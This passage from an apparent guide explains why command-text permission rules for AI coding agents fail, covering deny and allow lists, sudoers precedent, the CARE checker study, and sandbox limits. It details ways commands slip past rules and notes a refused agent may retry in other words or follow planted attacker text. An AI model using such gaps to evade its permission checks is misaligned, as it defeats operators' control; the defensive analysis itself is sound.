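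A program such as a database client can count the rows in a table or delete the table, and both commands start with the program's name. A rule that matches only the name, and not the query, is therefore either too strict or too loose.

Sometimes a command's text doesn't show its effect at all, as when the command runs a script. UT Austin's handout explains that permission rules govern tool calls, not the processes those calls start. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a program that opens the file itself. General web requests, like the one at PocketOS, pose the same problem.

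Allow rules can cover too much. In Claude Code, the words before the first asterisk limit what a rule allows. `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows everything `git` can do. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules with an asterisk where the subcommand (such as `log`) should be.

Users often create broad rules by accepting a suggestion in an approval prompt. Codex may propose a rule this way, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposed rule carefully. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. This helps users who read the prompt, but they still have to imagine which other commands start the same way.

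### Rules that never apply

Some rules fail because the program never applies them. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)`, which seems to cover writing files in a documentation folder, but it never checks files against that rule. The correct form is `Edit(docs/**)`, which covers all the built-in editing tools.

A path in a rule can also point to the wrong place. In a user's personal Claude Code settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` covers a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, not the one in the project. Claude Code also ignores the `.claudeignore` file that some users keep by analogy with `.gitignore`.

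Gemini CLI has a similar problem with servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Google warns against underscores in server names. Gemini CLI uses underscores to separate the server's name from the tool's, so it can misread a name like `my_server`, and rules for that server may "fail silently". A hyphen avoids the problem. Gemini CLI also ignores administrator policies supplied through a setting or a command-line option if the standard administrator folder already contains a policy file.

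When an agent runs in VS Code through Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, the software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's terminal rules. Those commands then run without a prompt even if a rule requires one. Setting a VS Code rule to `false` only makes the command require approval and doesn't block it, which could surprise someone who copied the rule from a deny list.

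A deny rule that never applies can go unnoticed until the agent runs the command the rule was supposed to stop. Claude Code warns about deny and ask rules for tools it doesn't recognise, and `claude doctor` lists certain skipped rules, but other ineffective rules may produce no warning.

### Harmless commands that get stopped

Matching text also stops harmless commands. One sample rule in Microsoft's guide requires approval for any command containing the word "dangerous". Where VS Code applies that rule, searching a log for the word would need approval.

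A command's options can also trigger a prompt. Claude Code normally runs `ps`, which lists running programs, without asking. In Manual mode, it asks first when an argument might also print the programs' environment variables, which often include credentials. It also asks before running a read-only `docker` command that selects containers on a different machine. These prompts have a reason, but most of the commands that trigger them are probably harmless.

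Users can't always remove such a prompt with a rule. In Claude Code, a rule can approve one exact `find` command that deletes files from a build folder, but not if the command contains an asterisk, because Claude Code treats the asterisk in the rule as a wildcard and still asks each time. Users can instead write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can approve the call.

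### An older warning about excluding commands

System administrators faced this problem long before AI agents existed. On Unix and Linux, `sudo` lets a user run commands with another account's rights, usually the administrator's. The `sudoers` file lists who may run what, and an exclamation mark before a command excludes it. An administrator can therefore try to permit everything except a few dangerous programs.

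The June 2025 version of Arch Linux's manual page *SUDOERS(5)* says that blocking a few commands while allowing the rest is generally ineffective, and that such restrictions are "advisory at best". The warning dates back to at least July 2013, when a patch in the Linux distribution CentOS added a note to the manual that allowing "all but a few" commands rarely works as intended.

The `sudo` manual describes users who want to get past a restriction. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to do that, so comparing it to those users exaggerates the danger in ordinary work. The comparison fits better when an agent is following text planted by an attacker, or when an overeager agent is refused and looks for another way to finish the task.

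The manual also shows why listing permitted programs isn't always enough. Once `sudo` starts a program, the program is "free to do whatever it pleases", including starting other programs. Administrators could permit only programs that can't start others, but the manual says this is often unworkable because so many programs can.

`sudo` can also stop a program from starting others, log each one it starts, or intercept each one and check it against the rules. Interception is the most relevant to agents because it checks the programs that start, whatever text led to them. But it can't control commands built into the shell or the files a shell reads and writes, and some programs don't work properly with it.

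`sudo` can also tie a permission to a file's contents. The rule includes a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and `sudo` refuses to run the file if its digest no longer matches. A similar check would make it much safer to let an agent run a maintenance script, because the permission would cover only the version a person had read.

Deny lists for agents have the weakness the manual describes. A June 2026 study of 1,709 real deny lists found that 69.0 to 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block.

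### What deny rules are still good for

An incomplete deny list can still prevent serious losses, because an agent that picks the wrong target by mistake has no reason to write the command in an unusual way. At DataTalks.Club, for instance, the agent ran `terraform destroy` in its ordinary form.

A UT Austin course handout describes rules that match command text as "guardrails against accidents". It includes the instructor's own settings, which allow every shell command except those that match about 20 deny rules for disasters such as formatting a disk. The instructor also commits and pushes all important work and reviews changes, and tells students not to start with such loose settings.

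Deny rules are also quick to write, add almost no delay, and produce the same result for the same command every time.

The earlier cost comparison gives a rough idea of their value. Allowing a request to delete the backup store had an expected cost of $2,000, and having a person do the job cost $30. Suppose a deny rule matches 95% of these requests, whether right or wrong, and the rest run:

```
Expected cost = 0.95 × $30 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $128.50
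```

A one-line configuration rule removes about 94% of the expected cost. But $100 of the remaining cost comes from the few requests the rule misses, so for a loss this large the engineer also needs the cloud service to refuse them.

The calculation assumes that the agent stops after a refusal. If it tries again in different words, the rule is less likely to match the second attempt. A clear reason for the refusal can help. OpenAI advises adding a recommended alternative to a rule that forbids a command, and Gemini CLI returns the rule's message to the model as well as the user. For example, a rule against deleting volumes could carry this message:

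```
An engineer deletes volumes. Put the volume's ID in your report and continue.
```

This gives the agent a way to finish its task without deleting anything. It's still only an instruction, so it can't replace a restriction on the agent's credential.

### Why allow lists fail more safely

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default applies to reworded commands as well as forgotten ones. When a command is worded in a way the list doesn't cover, an allow list leads to a prompt or a refusal, but a deny list may let the command run.

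Claude Code builds some of this caution into its rules. When a path goes through a symbolic link (a file name that points to another file), an allow rule applies only if both the link and the real file match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If Claude Code can't use a rule's pattern, an allow rule approves nothing, but a deny rule still protects the exact path written in it.

An allow list provides this safety by interrupting the engineer whenever the agent tries a command that isn't on the list. If an agent runs 300 commands a day, a list that covers 90% of them leaves 30 prompts, and getting down to three requires 99% coverage. The last few per cent are probably the hardest to cover, because troubleshooting involves commands that an engineer may need only once.

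These permission prompts also tempt users to allow every command that uses a given program, which removes the protection. UT Austin suggests adding allow rules one at a time, when a prompt has become annoying and the user can explain why skipping it is safe. This is slow, but it means someone can justify each rule.

For infrastructure, the sensible combination is an allow list of specific read-only commands, a prompt for anything unlisted, and a short deny list. The deny list still protects against an overly broad allow rule or a careless approval.

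### Tools with named operations

An engineer can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent tools that don't accept shell text. In Gemini CLI, a rule can allow only the `search` operation on a server for Jira. In Claude Code, the rule `mcp__github__get_*` allows any GitHub server operation whose name starts with `get_`. Both programs compare the rule with the operation's name, so the order of command options no longer matters.

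An infrastructure team could give an agent a `restart_service` tool whose only argument is a name from a fixed list of services. Ordinary software would then build the command. If the agent has no tool for deleting volumes, and no shell or other general tool, it cannot request the deletion.

Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages already works in a similar way. A rule names a domain, and Claude Code compares it with the host in the requested address. A wildcard at the end of a domain stands for only one part of the name, so it can't match a domain an attacker might register. Anthropic recommends this tool over rules that try to limit a general download command to certain addresses, but warns that the tool alone doesn't restrict network access if the agent can still use the shell.

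Rules that match named operations depend on the honesty and care of whoever wrote those operations. A badly designed `get_` operation can still change data. Gemini CLI can also match a label that describes a tool as read-only, but that label comes from the tool itself, so the rule still depends on the tool's author.

Rules that match arguments can have the same wording problem on a smaller scale. Claude Code can deny a tool call that has a particular argument value, but it compares the exact value the model sends, so a rule written for a model's short name doesn't match its full identifier. Limiting the argument to a fixed list of accepted values avoids this.

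Someone also has to build and maintain each operation. That effort is easiest to justify for changes an agent makes often, such as restarts. Diagnosis is less predictable, so an agent may still need a shell for it, preferably with a read-only credential.

### Parsing commands before matching them

If an agent keeps its shell, the agent program can parse a command before comparing it with the rules. Besides splitting compound commands, some programs convert different names for the same command into one. For PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, Claude Code ignores capitalisation and replaces common short names with full ones, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder's contents, also covers `dir`.

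Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took this approach further. CARE checks a single shell command in three stages before it runs. First, it rewrites the command in a standard form without executing it. Next, it parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1, covering the type of operation, the files involved, any match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and suspicious structure. It combines them as follows:

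```
Risk = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows commands with a risk below 0.15 and denies those at 0.35 or above. Commands in between go to the third stage. There, CARE denies the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as an attempt to write to a protected file. Otherwise a language model decides, and it must deny the command when unsure. In one example, the type of operation scores 0.6 and everything else scores 0, so the risk is 0.18 and the model decides.

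Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands that they had not used to choose its settings. They compared it with other checkers, including plain text patterns, a language model that judged every command, and Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM.

| Checker | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
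| Language model on every command | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE stopped far more dangerous commands than the text patterns did and blocked few harmless ones. Its language model reviewed only 23 of the 549 commands and cleared three harmless ones that the rest of the system would have blocked. Three cases are too few to rule out chance.

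Liu and colleagues also tested the version without a language model after removing parts of it. It stopped 73.2% of dangerous commands without the parser, 52.7% without the analysis of files and 42.3% without the classification of operations. On this test, identifying what a program does and which files it acts on contributed much more than parsing.

The test used similar numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, unlike real work. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block 90 harmless ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistaken. A stricter threshold increases that share. With the bottom threshold lowered from 0.15 to 0.10, the version without a language model stopped 96.8% of dangerous commands but blocked 23.1% of harmless ones.

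CARE did less well on unfamiliar material. On three outside collections, it blocked between 8% and 13% of harmless commands, some of which Liu and colleagues had selected because they looked dangerous. On one of these collections, a set of published attack scripts, the 22 text patterns balanced catches and false alarms better than CARE did. The scripts used stock phrases that simple patterns recognise, which supports the case for plain deny rules against familiar dangers.

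Liu and colleagues also ran 600 commands in isolated containers to see how many succeeded as attacks. A language model had written the commands in response to requests for attacks. Without protection, 74.8% succeeded. CARE reduced this to 52.5%, but the version without a language model reduced it to 37.3%, because CARE's model had approved some commands that the other stages had flagged. The same model wrote and judged the attacks, so a different judge might do better.

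These results provide little evidence about honest mistakes on infrastructure, because most of the dangerous commands in the main test came from collections of attack techniques. CARE doesn't receive the user's request or the conversation, so it can't detect when a valid command names the wrong database. It also checks each command separately and can miss harm that builds up over several steps.

A parser can also have bugs. Liu and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93 that let commands bypass the read-only check.

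### Testing a rule before relying on it

Tests can reveal rules that don't match what their author intended. In Codex, an engineer could add two example commands to the rule against deleting storage claims. The rule should match the deletion command as the agent normally writes it, but not a command that only lists the claims. Codex's separate checking command accepts several rule files at once, so a team can also see how its rules combine with a user's own.

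A full trial checks whether the action was blocked, as well as whether the rule matched the command. In a UT Austin exercise, students tell Codex to write a file outside its permitted folders. They then refuse its request for approval and confirm that no file appeared. An infrastructure team can run a similar test in a disposable cloud account by asking the agent to delete an empty volume, then checking with the provider that the volume still exists.

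The team should repeat these trials after updates because matching behaviour changes. Before version 2.1.268, for instance, a Claude Code deny rule written with a linked folder's path didn't protect the same files under their real path. Even thorough tests cover only the command forms somebody thought to include.

### What a sandbox can and can't limit

A sandbox limits what a process can do, however the agent worded the command. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and according to Anthropic, every process that a command starts inherits the same limits. File isolation prevents changes outside the working folder, so if a script tries to delete files elsewhere, the operating system blocks it even if no permission rule caught it. Anthropic explains that network isolation sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which permits connections only to approved domains.

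The sandbox doesn't replace permission rules. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (August 2026) explains that the sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. Permission rules cover that tool. The two layers also resolve conflicts differently, because a sandbox setting that allows reading a path overrides one that denies it. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows, and UT Austin says it's off by default.

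A sandbox gives much weaker protection to a remote service. Suppose an agent needs to list the volumes in a cloud account, so an engineer allows connections to the provider. A request to delete a volume goes to the same provider with the same credential. Anthropic's proxy checks the host name by default and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish the two requests. The provider accepts the credential and deletes the volume on its own servers, where the sandbox has no effect.

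Blocking the provider altogether would prevent the deletion, but the agent couldn't do its job. File restrictions can help if they keep a powerful credential out of the agent's reach. At PocketOS, someone would have had to know that the file containing the token was dangerous.

A company can also use a proxy that decrypts requests or, as Anthropic also suggests, the kind described earlier that adds the credential to each request. Either could be set up to allow requests that list volumes and reject those that delete them, but someone would have to maintain rules for each service's operations. The provider can usually make the same distinction through the credential's permissions, which is why restricted credentials and deletion locks remain necessary.

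Restoring the agent's local files afterwards doesn't reverse completed deployments or changes to external services either, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.
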